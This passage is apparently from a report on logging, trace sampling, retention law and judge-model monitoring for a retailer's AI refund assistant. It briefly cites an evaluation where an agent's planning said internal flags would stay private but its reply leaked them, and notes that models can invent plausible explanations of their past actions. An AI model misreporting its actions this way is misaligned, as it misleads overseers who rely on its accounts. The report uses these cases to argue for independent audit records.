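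The requested and responding models have separate fields because they can differ. In OpenTelemetry's example, the software requests "gpt-4" and the model that responds is "gpt-4-0613". A provider may offer a general name and change which dated version it refers to. A retailer that logs only the general name would not see when the provider switched versions. Logging the responding model's name does not reveal every problem, either. In Anthropic's 2025 routing bug, the misconfigured servers were presumably still running Sonnet 4, so the name would have been correct while the answers got worse.

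Each tool call gets its own span, with a name such as "execute_tool issue_refund". The tool's name is a recommended field, but its arguments and result are opt-in. For a document search, the query text and the documents found are also opt-in. The minimum entry for a document is an identifier and a relevance score, without the edition, so the retailer should give each edition of its policy a different identifier. The standard operations don't include filter checks or human approvals, so the retailer has to add its own fields for those.

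OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds a span that covers an agent's whole run and records the agent's name, identifier and version where available. It distinguishes agents that run inside a company's own program from agent services that run elsewhere. If the retailer builds the assistant itself, its own code can produce all ten spans, but if it rents a finished agent, its software may record only one long call, with whatever detail about the steps inside the supplier chooses to export.

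Suppliers have begun to export more trace data. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic added OpenTelemetry trace export to its Claude platform as a public beta in October 2026. But a provider's servers can't record what the retailer's payment service did with a refund request. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) describes a similar limit for gateways, programs that a company can route its model traffic through. A gateway can record models, delays and token counts, but it misses searches and tool work that happen inside the application. Wang's company, TrueFoundry, sells a gateway, which makes this admission more credible.

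OpenTelemetry encourages developers to write the spans for tools that their own code runs. For the refund assistant, this means the retailer has to write the span that records the payment, which is the most important one to keep.

### Whether to store the text

With default settings, staff could see from the trace of the disputed refund that a tool named issue_refund ran for 0.7 seconds without an error, but not the order number, the €45 or the 2025 policy.

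OpenTelemetry leaves out content by default, meaning the text of prompts, outputs and tool data. A company that wants content can capture it in two ways. It can put the text on the spans themselves, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable when the volume is manageable and either privacy rules don't apply or the storage complies with them, as in testing before release. Or it can put the text in a separate store and leave only a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this for live systems where volume or sensitive data is a concern, since the company can then give different people access to each store.

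The default exists because such text is often large and sensitive, which raises storage costs and creates problems with regulation and access. Size is a minor problem for the refund assistant. At ten model calls per conversation and 20 kilobytes of text per call, 200,000 conversations a month produce 40 gigabytes. Sensitivity is a larger problem because customers type their addresses, and some explain that they need the heated blanket back soon because of their arthritis. Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, warns that a company's tracing supplier probably has looser access controls than the company's own database.

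It makes sense for the retailer to record amounts, order numbers, document identifiers and check results on every refund's spans, because they are short and staff need them in nearly every dispute. The conversation itself can go to the separate store. According to Holloran, a single setting controls the capture of both messages and tool arguments, and it defaults to `NO_CONTENT`. The retailer can record the amount and order number independently of this setting by writing them to custom fields.

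Under OpenTelemetry's text, software that stores content separately should run the upload step whether or not it keeps the trace. A retailer that keeps one trace in a hundred could therefore be storing every customer's words, mostly with no trace that refers to them. OpenTelemetry has also yet to define a common format for the references, so each company has to devise its own.

Turning off content logging doesn't keep every secret out, either. Kröhling (2026), in *Where Sensitive Data Hides in OpenTelemetry Pipelines, and How to Find It*, describes a bank that started a program with a password in its command line. The recording software copied the whole command line into the background information attached to every span, which accidentally sent the password to the bank's observability supplier. Kröhling's company makes a detector for such leaks and has a reason to tell the story, but the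 mechanism is ordinary. The retailer should search its own spans for passwords and addresses before sending them to anyone.

### A standard still in development

Work on OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions began in April 2024, according to Greptime (2026), and the fields have changed a lot since then. Version 1.37, for example, replaced a separate event for each message with three combined fields for instructions, inputs and outputs. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) records that in June 2026 version 1.42.0 moved all the generative AI conventions to their own repository, where they can develop at their own pace. OpenTelemetry no longer maintains the old pages.

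The new repository had no official release when Wang checked on 21 August. On 4 December, Holloran found that everything in it still had the status "Development", which means names can change.

The name of the field for input that a provider stores for reuse seems to have changed already. It contained "cache_creation" before the move, and Holloran gives it as "cache_write". If an update to the recording software changes a name like this and the retailer's chart still uses the old one, the chart goes blank with no error. OpenTelemetry advises that older recording software keep producing its existing names unless the user opts in to new ones, so two products that both support the conventions may use different versions of the names.

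Providers may use the same name for different counts. Under the conventions, "input tokens" should include cached text. OpenAI's count includes it, as Holloran explains, but Anthropic's covers only the uncached part. If a retailer copied each provider's figure for an input of 10,000 tokens with 9,000 in the cache, it would record 10,000 for OpenAI and 1,000 for Anthropic, and would think that Anthropic's model was processing a tenth as much text.

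Holloran advises keeping the recording software at a fixed version and avoiding dashboards that break when a field is renamed. The retailer can also check its software's actual output against the conventions after every update, which would catch most renamed fields. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a trial in which AI agents write the recording code and use a program called Weaver to make this check, while engineers review the plan and the code.

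Unsettled field names are a poor reason to delay logging, because the retailer can rename fields later but can't recover data it didn't record.

### Which traces to keep

Busy services often save money by keeping only some of their traces. This is called sampling, and the simplest method is to choose traces at random.

Suppose a thief tries a new trick in 20 conversations. If the retailer keeps a share *p* of traces at random, the chance that it keeps at least one of the 20 is 1 − (1 − *p*)^20. If it keeps 1% of traces, that chance is 18%, so it will probably have no record of the attack. If it keeps 10%, the chance rises to 88%.

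A single trace looks like one odd conversation, so staff need at least two to suspect a pattern. At a 10% rate, the chance of capturing at least one is 88%, but the chance of capturing at least two is only 61%. At a 1% rate, the chance of capturing at least two is under 2%.

In head sampling, the software decides at the start of a task whether to keep its trace. It never has to store or send the traces it drops, but it can base the decision only on information available at the start. OpenTelemetry recommends recording the operation, provider, requested model and server address at that point so that the sampler can use them. All of these would be the same for the thief as for everyone else.

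In tail sampling, the software waits until a task has finished before deciding whether to keep its trace. It can then keep every trace that contains an error, a blocked reply or a refund issued without a prior eligibility check. But it has to record and transmit every span, gather each task's spans in one place and hold them until the task ends. If it stops waiting before a slow step finishes, it decides based on an incomplete trace.

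Tail sampling can also miss problems that emerge only after a trace is complete. At 9.4 seconds, the disputed refund showed no sign of a problem because the customer was eligible, the payment went through and the filter allowed the reply. A rule that kept only errors would have dropped the trace, leaving no record to check when the complaint arrived. It is better to select traces by what is at stake. The retailer can keep every trace in which the assistant considered a refund, including those in which it refused one, so that wrongful refusals are also recorded.

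If the assistant pays 20,000 refunds a month and refuses another 10,000, keeping a trace of each gives 30,000 traces. Adding a random 1% of the other 170,000 conversations brings the total to 31,700, or about 16% of all conversations. This captures every use of a refund trick, but if someone uses a trick 20 times to extract internal notes without mentioning a refund, the chance of keeping even one trace of it is only 18%. To raise that chance to 95%, the retailer would have to keep about 14% of the non-refund conversations. It should also mark which traces it kept at random, because the others would distort any estimate of how often the assistant fails.

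At 40 gigabytes a month, this retailer could avoid most of the problem by keeping every trace until the usual time for complaints has passed, and only then sampling. A company with a thousand times the traffic may not be able to keep everything that long. Neither company should sample its audit records, because every refund needs one.

### Why the model's explanation is weaker evidence

Staff could ask the assistant why it deducted €15 instead of reading the trace. Its answer would be fluent and might be right.

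But that answer is new text, which the model generates from whatever is in its input at the time. If the policy extract is no longer there, the model cannot use it and may produce a plausible reason instead. The provider may also have replaced the model since January. A leading question, such as "was it the opened-box fee?", can easily lead the model to say yes.

Text that the model wrote before it acted is somewhat better, but it still isn't a record of the action. In the data-leakage evaluation, the refund agent's planning text indicated that the customer's internal flags would stay private, but its reply listed them. In Mohammadi's simulated support desk, a careless agent could send the same reply as a careful one, so the reply didn't show whether the agent had checked anything.

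Customers can also influence the model's explanation. If a customer writes "your supervisor has approved this", the model may repeat it as the reason for the refund. The approval field, by contrast, comes from the software supervisors use to approve refunds, and it contains a supervisor's name only if one of them approved this refund. The model can't skip or reword that record, provided it can't write to the log. If the retailer gives the model a tool for adding notes such as "reason for refund", the retailer should label them in the log as the model's text.

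Infrastructure records are incomplete too, because spans don't expose a model's private reasoning, as Wang notes. The trace shows that the old policy went in and a request for €45 came out, but not that the policy caused the deduction. To test that, staff can run the same input 20 times with the old policy and 20 times with the new one, and compare the amounts. They need the full text of the input to do this, which is the best argument for storing content somewhere. They can use the model's explanation for ideas about what to test.

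### The entries missing from Copilot's audit log

Infrastructure records can also be incomplete, and then they mislead people more than a model's explanation would, because people trust them. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search a company's files to answer employees' questions. In 2025 Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of Pistachio, found that users could get information from a file through Copilot without the audit log recording it. According to Neowin's *Microsoft Copilot's quiet flaw exposes audit log failures*, Korman found this by chance, without a complicated attack, and warned that a malicious insider could use it to access sensitive files undetected.

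Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft, which reportedly rated it "important" and fixed it on 17 August 2025 (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1218*). Microsoft patched Copilot directly and said it wouldn't tell customers, so Korman published the finding. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* confirms that, after the fix, the audit records listed the files Copilot had reviewed in SharePoint Online, Microsoft's document storage service, to construct its answers.

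A customer in this case could have taken the right precautions, switching on audit logging and relying on the infrastructure's record instead of asking Copilot what it had read, and still been misled. An investigator who found no log entry for a confidential file would reasonably have concluded that nobody had opened it. OpenTelemetry's *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026) describes the general problem that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting.

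Korman was right to publish the fault in Copilot's log, which Microsoft had repaired without telling customers. Microsoft made the repair on its own side, so customers had nothing to install, and for many faults that would be enough to justify silence. Customers needed to know about this one because the repair presumably couldn't add entries for files that Copilot had already read. A company that had used the log to clear a departing employee of copying a client list had good reason to reopen the question, but it had to know about the gap first.

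The retailer can partly protect itself by comparing two independent records. If the payment service paid 20,000 refunds last month and the audit log has 19,640 entries, 360 refunds went unrecorded, which is a fault even if they were all correct.

Document reads are harder to check than payments because an assistant that answers from a search index may never open the original file, so the file store would have no access to count. The retailer can have a test account request a known document every day, in several different wordings, and check that the log entry appears. This would quickly reveal that logging had stopped altogether, but it would reveal a gap like Copilot's only if one of the wordings happened to trigger it.

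A stricter option for refunds is to have the refund function write its audit record first and pay only if the write succeeds. A logging fault will then delay legitimate refunds, and customers will complain to the retailer within the hour.

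## How long logs are kept and who may read them

Staff sometimes need the full text of a conversation to investigate a fault, but that text contains customers' private details. Keeping logs longer helps the retailer explain what its assistant did, but it also leaves more that a thief, an opponent in court or a curious colleague could read.

### The argument for keeping everything

Engineers who have had to investigate a fault without records often want to keep every record for good. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

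1. Nobody can know in advance which record an investigation will need.
2. The retailer can always delete a record later, but can't recover one it has deleted.
3. Storage costs almost nothing.
4. A stored record does no harm unless somebody misuses it, and good security prevents that.
5. So the retailer should keep everything.

Nobody can predict which records will matter. The retailer could find the customers charged under the 2025 returns policy only because it had recorded which documents each search returned. But records lose value with age. Most complaints about a refund arrive within weeks, and a three-year-old transcript reveals little about an assistant whose model, instructions and policies have all changed since.

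Text is cheap to store. At 40 gigabytes a month, five years of conversations take up 2.4 terabytes, which would cost about €48 a month at an assumed €0.02 per gigabyte a month. Observability suppliers usually charge much more. Labour costs more than storage, because somebody has to secure the archive and search it whenever a customer asks for a copy of her data.

Stored logs can do harm if they are stolen or exposed, and the potential harm grows the longer they are kept. If the retailer keeps text for three months, a thief who breaks in can take 600,000 conversations, but if it keeps everything for five years, the thief can take 12 million. Good security makes a break-in less likely, but someone can still expose the logs by mistake. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet. It held more than a million lines of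 logs, including chat histories and secret keys.

The records also cover employees. When a refund needs human approval, the trace records who approved it and how long they took. The retailer has good reason to check these times, because two-second approvals provide little control. But a manager could also use them to rank staff by speed, which would push staff towards two-second approvals. The retailer can avoid most of this problem by reporting approval times for the whole team, without names. In Germany, a works council has a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff.

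There is also pressure to record more about staff. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient where people and AI work together on high-risk tasks, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. That seems right about the failures, but a log detailed enough to show weak oversight also shows in detail how someone spends their working day, so it needs stricter limits on who can read it.

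That leaves the claim that the retailer can always delete later, which a US court case has put to the test.

### The order that stopped OpenAI deleting chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles to build AI models. The Times and other news organisations wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often the chatbot reproduced their work.

In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence in the case, refused to make OpenAI preserve everything. She asked instead whether it could separate or anonymise the chats users had asked it to delete. The news organisations renewed their request, and OpenAI still didn't say whether it would keep those chats without a court order. On 13 May, Wang's *Order* (2025) directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user had requested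 the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

OpenAI (2025) objected the next day, arguing in a letter to the judge that the order would make it disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people. According to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025), the court considered it premature to weigh the burden against the benefit and wanted the data preserved until it had a fuller record. On 26 June the district judge, Sidney Stein, also refused to lift the order, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports. He accepted the inference that some users might delete chats because they had used the model to infringe copyright.

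The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It also covered companies that used OpenAI's API, unless they had a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI never stores their inputs and outputs. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu.

A retailer with an ordinary API account would therefore have been affected by a lawsuit it had nothing to do with. OpenAI normally removes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days. If the retailer had promised its customers deletion within that time, it would have been unable to keep the promise in May 2025.

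OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved on 9 October. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still requires OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. OpenAI must also keep preserving logs from accounts linked to website domains that the news organisations identified, wherever the users are.

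The order only required OpenAI to keep data. A separate dispute decided what the news organisations could see. On 5 January 2026 Stein upheld orders to produce 20 million de-identified logs, out of the tens of billions that OpenAI keeps in the ordinary course of business (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026). The sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024 and left out deleted chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. OpenAI had offered to search for conversations involving the news organisations' work and produce only those, but the judges rejected this (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). So most of the people whose chats were in the sample had probably never asked for a news article. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for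 OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

Deleting logs also carries legal risk. In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to sanction OpenAI. News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that it deleted billions of conversations or compressed them so that nobody could search them, and that deletions continued after the May 2025 order. They want the jury to hear about this. In August OpenAI accused them of trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). It is unclear whether the court has ruled.

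The retailer should adopt a deletion schedule before any dispute arises, because deletion that starts after a complaint looks like hiding evidence. It also needs a way to suspend deletion for particular records, so that one lawsuit doesn't force it to keep everything. Its privacy notice should promise deletion "unless the law requires us to keep the data", as OpenAI's did. If the retailer wants to be sure that its provider can't be made to keep customers' words, it needs an agreement under which the provider never stores them. It would then depend on its own logs for any investigation.

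### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires some companies to keep logs, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists one group of these systems, which includes those for hiring, education, credit scoring, law enforcement and certain uses of biometrics. Annex I covers the other group, which is AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and toys.

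A refund assistant is in neither group. The retailer would come under these rules if it used a model to screen job applicants or to decide who may pay in instalments. A system built to evaluate individual employees from their approval times would probably count too, because the list includes monitoring workers' performance.

The European Commission's *Article 12* page says a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)* reproduces the purposes that determine which events must be recorded. The logs must help people identify situations where the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer. For most systems, the law doesn't list the fields to log, so the provider has to work out what to record from those purposes.

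Paragraph 3 of *Article 12* sets minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. These requirements apply only to remote biometric identification, but BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance guide, lists nearly the same items as though they applied to every high-risk system. A hiring tool, for example, may have no reference database to record.

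Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep the automatically generated logs under their control. If the logs are only on the provider's servers, the provider must keep them, and a deployer that exports a copy must keep that copy. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

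None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed for compliance were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the dates without changing the three articles. The law firm Cooley sets out the old and new deadlines:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, such as hiring or credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
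| Annex I, such as AI in medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use before those dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. That exemption may not last long for language-model systems, because their owners often replace the underlying model within a year, although the regulation doesn't settle whether a new model counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Cooley and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) both present 2030 as the deadline for all such systems, but the regulation sets that deadline in its paragraph on systems already on the market, so a public body that buys a new system in 2028 shouldn't rely on it.

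### What the GDPR limits

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to the refund assistant. The AI Act sets a minimum retention period for some logs, whereas the GDPR requires a company to justify every personal record it keeps, whatever the level of risk.

Under the purpose rule in Article 5, a company must collect personal data for stated purposes and not later use it in incompatible ways. If the retailer states that it keeps conversations to settle disputes, detect fraud and find faults, it can't then hand one to the marketing department because the customer mentioned a new baby. Training a model on the conversations and using them to rank staff would each need their own legal justification.

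The storage rule in the same article lets a company keep data in identifiable form only as long as its purposes require. It sets no fixed period, so the retailer has to choose one and be able to defend it. Saying that the data might be needed one day is a poor defence, because that would justify keeping any record indefinitely.

Customers can also ask for early deletion. If the woman with the headphones asks on day 20, the retailer generally has to delete her conversation unless it needs the text for a legal claim or must keep it under another law. Bookkeeping law still requires the retailer to keep the accounting record of her €60 refund.

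The AI Act and the GDPR conflict less than they seem to. Regulation 2026/1744 restates that the AI Act leaves the GDPR intact, with narrow exceptions. Article 12 of the AI Act requires a record of events, which for most systems doesn't have to include every word of a conversation. A company with a high-risk system could keep its traces for six months and delete the conversation text sooner, provided the traces are detailed enough to show what the system did.

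One of the exceptions could help the retailer check whether the assistant wrongly refuses some ethnic groups more often than others. The GDPR tightly restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, but the new Article 4a lets deployers use such data to detect and correct bias where strictly necessary, even in systems that aren't high-risk. The bias must be of a serious kind, such as unlawful discrimination, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the task. The retailer must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

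Under the GDPR, a duty in EU or national law can justify refusing a deletion request, but a US court order isn't automatically such a duty. On its page about the case, OpenAI raised the question of whether the preservation order violated the GDPR, but answered only that it had to follow the law and that the demand didn't meet its privacy standards.

### Technical measures and where they fail

**Redaction** software can remove personal details before text is stored, such as by replacing a card number with "[CARD]". It finds card numbers easily because they follow a fixed pattern, but names and addresses are harder. If 60,000 conversations a month each contain an address and the software catches 98% of them, the organisation still stores 1,200 addresses a month. The software also misses details that identify somebody indirectly, such as "I'm the only dentist in the village".

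Redaction can also remove too much. If the software mistakes order numbers for phone numbers, staff can no longer connect the conversation to the order. In the OpenAI case, the news organisations complained that heavy redaction had made the 20 million logs "unusable". A partial remedy is to replace each name with its own code and use that code throughout, so that staff can still follow one customer across several conversations. Under the GDPR, the coded logs remain personal data for anyone who can reverse the code.

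**Separate stores and access records.** The retailer already keeps conversation text apart from its traces. It can also require staff to enter a case number before they open the text, and it can record who read which conversation and when. These records discourage snooping only if somebody checks them, so a person outside customer service should review a sample each month. The retailer also has to block other ways of reaching the text. If an internal AI assistant can search the log store, an employee without permission may be able to read a conversation by asking the assistant for it.

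**Timed deletion.** Databases can delete records automatically at a set age, but copies may remain in a backup, a spreadsheet an analyst exported, a test set and the tracing supplier's systems. The retailer can check for remaining copies by creating a fake conversation with an unusual phrase, then searching everywhere for that phrase the day after the conversation should have been deleted.

**Hash chains.** An audit record is much less useful if somebody can quietly change a €200 refund to €20. In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's hash from the entry itself and the previous entry's hash:

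hash of entry *n* = H(entry *n* + hash of entry *n* − 1)

Any later change to an entry therefore produces a mismatch. If someone alters entry 5,000 in a log of 20,000, they must recompute every hash from there to the end to hide it. A computer can do this in well under a second, so the chain alone doesn't stop an insider who can rewrite the whole log. The retailer can guard against this by sending the latest hash to its outside auditor every night. A rewritten log then won't match the auditor's hash, although a change made before that night's hash is sent may still go unnoticed.

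A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded every event. The gaps in Copilot's audit log could have occurred in a valid chain.

Hash chains also make deletion difficult, because removing an entry breaks the chain. The usual solution is to put only a hash of the personal text in the chain and keep the text elsewhere, where the retailer can delete it. But somebody can recover a short text from its hash by hashing every possibility until one matches. There are only a billion nine-digit phone numbers, and a graphics card can test them all in seconds. To prevent this, the software should add a long random string to the text before hashing it, and delete that string along with the text.

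**Summaries across conversations.** Managers can learn much of what they want to know without reading anybody's chats. Anthropic built a system for this called Clio, which it described in December 2024. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, a model writes a description of each group, and Clio discards groups that are too small. Analysts can then read the descriptions without opening the conversations.

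With a system like this, the retailer might see in January that complaints about fees on opened headphones had doubled. It would be much less likely to notice a thief, because if it discards groups with fewer than 50 customers, someone who tries a trick 20 times from one account never appears. The method also relies on a model to leave out private details, which it will sometimes fail to do, and the retailer still has to keep the original text until the model has summarised it.

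### A schedule for the refund assistant

The retailer can now set a period for each kind of record:

| Record | Kept for | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Audit record of each refund | As long as bookkeeping law requires, often six to ten years | Finance staff and auditors |
| Traces of refund decisions, without conversation text | 24 months | Service staff for their own cases; engineers, with customer names hidden |
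| Other traces, without conversation text | 90 days, then a random 1% for up to a year | Engineers, with customer names hidden |
| Text of conversations about refunds | 90 days | Staff with an open case number |
| Text of other conversations | 60 days | Staff with an open case number |
| Text of conversations about heat, smoke or swelling | 3 years | The product safety team and lawyers |
| Records of who read conversation text | 24 months | A reviewer outside customer service |
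| Old instructions and policy editions | 24 months after last use | Engineers and service staff |
| Metrics and group summaries | 5 years | Managers |

The 24-month retention period comes from EU consumer law, which makes sellers liable for faults that appear within two years of delivery. If the assistant wrongly refuses a customer in the first month, the customer may come back in the twentieth, and staff will need to see what the assistant decided and which policy it used.

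The 90-day period is long enough only if nearly all complaints about a conversation arrive by then, which the retailer should check against its own figures. Other conversations lead to fewer disputes, so 60 days is enough. A 30-day limit would be risky. Anthropic took a month to fix its 2025 routing bug, and under that limit the earliest evidence would have started to disappear just as the engineers finished.

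If a customer complains 80 days after a conversation, staff mark the conversation so that the software keeps it until they close the case. For a lawsuit, a named lawyer lists the records to keep and reviews the list every three months, because people easily forget to end these holds.

If 30,000 conversations a month involve a refund decision and 200 mention a dangerous fault, the retailer holds the text of about 440,000 conversations at any time. That is under 4% of the 12 million it would have after five years of keeping everything.

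In exchange, the retailer loses some evidence. If it discovers in June that the assistant mishandled a certain kind of request in January, staff can see the amounts, documents and versions involved in the traces, but they can't replay the customers' exact words. They will have to write similar messages and hope that these trigger the same fault. To help with this, the retailer could keep a small set of conversations for longer, once a person has removed the identifying details.

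Conversations about dangerous faults are an exception because they may be needed as evidence in an injury claim. Under EU product liability law, someone injured by a battery generally has three years to bring a claim, starting when they knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who was responsible. The claim might depend on whether the assistant told the customer to keep charging the tablet, which only the text of the conversation can show.

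## How behaviour is observed in production

Even with the records in place, the head of customer service needs to know whether the refund assistant is staying within its limits. The most important limit is 250 wrong refunds a month, or 0.125% of conversations, based on the €10,000 the board is willing to lose. Faults this rare are hard to count, and most of the easier methods give a wrong answer.

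### Observability, monitoring and evaluation

Suppliers often sell these three things as one product, but they do different jobs.

Observability depends on whether staff can use the records to answer questions nobody planned for, as they did when they traced the missing €15 for the headphones to an outdated returns policy.

Monitoring means repeatedly measuring chosen signals from a running system, such as refunds per hour. Evaluation means grading outputs against a standard, for example by checking whether a reply states the returns policy correctly. A team that grades a fresh sample of live conversations every week is doing both. Rao and colleagues use "monitoring" for any measurement of a system in at least partial use, including evaluation.

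A company can be good at one of these and poor at another. The retailer could have excellent traces that nobody looks at until a customer complains, or many charts and no way to find out why one of them moved. Choosing which signals to monitor is also hard. A participant in the NIST workshops said that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how".

### Five signals and their blind spots

| Signal | Example | What it misses |
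|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Every refund must follow an eligibility check | Faults that nobody wrote a rule for |
| Judge model | A model grades whether the reply states the policy correctly | Faults outside the text it receives, and some inside it |
| Customer complaints | "You still owe me €15" | Mistakes in the customer's favour, and customers who give up |
| Human review | Staff check a random sample each week | Rare faults, unless the sample is large |
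| Business outcomes | Refund costs, repeat purchases | The cause, and any fault that saves money |

No fixed rule caught the headphones fault, because the assistant had checked eligibility and the refund was below €200. Somebody could add a rule that faulty goods get a full refund, but probably only after seeing this case. Rules are still worth having because they cost almost nothing, run on every conversation and always give the same result for the same trace.

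A judge model can assess meaning, which a rule can't. But if the retailer gives the judge only the documents that the assistant found, the judge will compare a €45 refund with the 2025 policy and approve it. The judge needs the policy in force that day and the trace as well as the reply, since Mohammadi's judge couldn't detect skipped checks from the reply alone.

The customer did notice. Customers are good at spotting underpayment, but someone wrongly refunded €60 for headphones she dropped in the bath has no reason to report it. The retailer's main limit is on wrong payments, the mistakes customers are least likely to report. Pinterest, the image-sharing service, has a similar problem, because some people don't report harmful content they were looking for. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues,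 2026) describes how the company measures the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. That share correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports.

A reviewer who knows the 2026 policy would have caught the deduction if the conversation was in the sample. Reviewers also disagree about borderline cases. At Pinterest, the majority verdict of three reviewers differed measurably from a single reviewer's.

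An unlawful 25% fee on broken headphones lowers refund costs, so the finance team would have seen an improvement in a chart of those costs.

### Correcting a judge's errors

Of these methods, only a judge model can assess the meaning of every conversation at an acceptable cost. Pinterest cut its labelling costs by about 95% when it switched from human labellers to models. But judge models make mistakes, so the share of conversations they flag is not the true error rate.

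Two numbers describe its mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of faulty answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of sound answers that it leaves alone. If *p* is the true rate of faulty answers, the flags come from two sources:

flagged rate = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

The first term counts faults the judge caught and the second counts false alarms. Collecting the terms in *p* gives:

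flagged rate = *p* × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and therefore:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to language models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

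Suppose the retailer's judge looks for replies that misstate policy. It has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, and it flags 3% of replies:

(0.03 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 ÷ 0.78 = 1.3%

The raw figure was more than twice the true one, because most of the flags were false alarms.

False alarms matter even more for rarer faults. If the retailer uses a judge with the same accuracy to look for wrong refunds, and the true rate is exactly at the 0.125% limit, then out of 200,000 conversations:

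- 250 contain a wrong refund, and the judge flags 200 of them
- 199,750 don't, and the judge flags 3,995 of them

Only about one flag in 21 is correct. Counting all 4,195 flags as correct would put the rate at 2.1%, almost 17 times the limit, although the assistant is within the limit. Improving the judge's sensitivity wouldn't help much, because a judge that caught all 250 real cases would still raise the 3,995 false alarms.

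Pinterest's engineers reached the same conclusion about their own rare categories. If one view in 1,000 breaks a rule, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections wrong. They therefore write the judge's instructions mainly to avoid false alarms, and they apply the correction once the false-alarm rate exceeds roughly a tenth of the measured rate. The refund assistant's false-alarm rate is two thirds of its measured rate (2% against 3%), so the retailer should never report the uncorrected number.

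The flags are still useful for finding faults. Staff find one wrong refund in every 21 flagged conversations they read, compared with one in every 800 when they read at random. The retailer can repay or investigate those cases, but another 50 wrong refunds went unflagged.

### How much the corrected figure is worth

The retailer knows its judge's specificity only from a sample that people have checked. Suppose staff checked 500 sound replies and found that the judge had wrongly flagged 10 of them, which gives the 98%. Another sample of 500 could, by chance, have contained 5 or 15 wrong flags. The specificity would then be 99% or 97%, and the corrected rate 2.5% or zero.

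Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty as well as ordinary sampling uncertainty. If the judge has read 10,000 replies, and staff have checked 500 sound ones and 100 faulty ones, a simple version of their formula gives a margin of about ±1.6 percentage points. The true rate could be anywhere from zero to 2.9%. Nearly all of that margin comes from having checked only 500 sound replies, so the retailer should focus on checking more of those. With 5,000 sound replies and the same 100 faulty ones, the margin falls to about ±0.7 points.

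But by then staff have checked 5,100 replies. If they had instead picked 5,100 at random and counted the faulty ones, the margin of error would have been about ±0.3 points without using a judge.

Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge beats direct counting. Its chance is best when about half of the answers are faulty, and it does worse as faults become rare. They also tested seven judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models answered better. None was accurate enough to beat counting the human labels directly, though the strongest came close. On an easier benchmark, even a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, was accurate enough. Newer judges will do better, but the retailer's faults are rare, so its judge has to be very accurate.

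A different method, PPI++, combines both sources. It starts from the rate that people found in their sample and adjusts it:

rate = human-checked rate + λ × (judge's flag rate on all replies − judge's flag rate on the checked replies)

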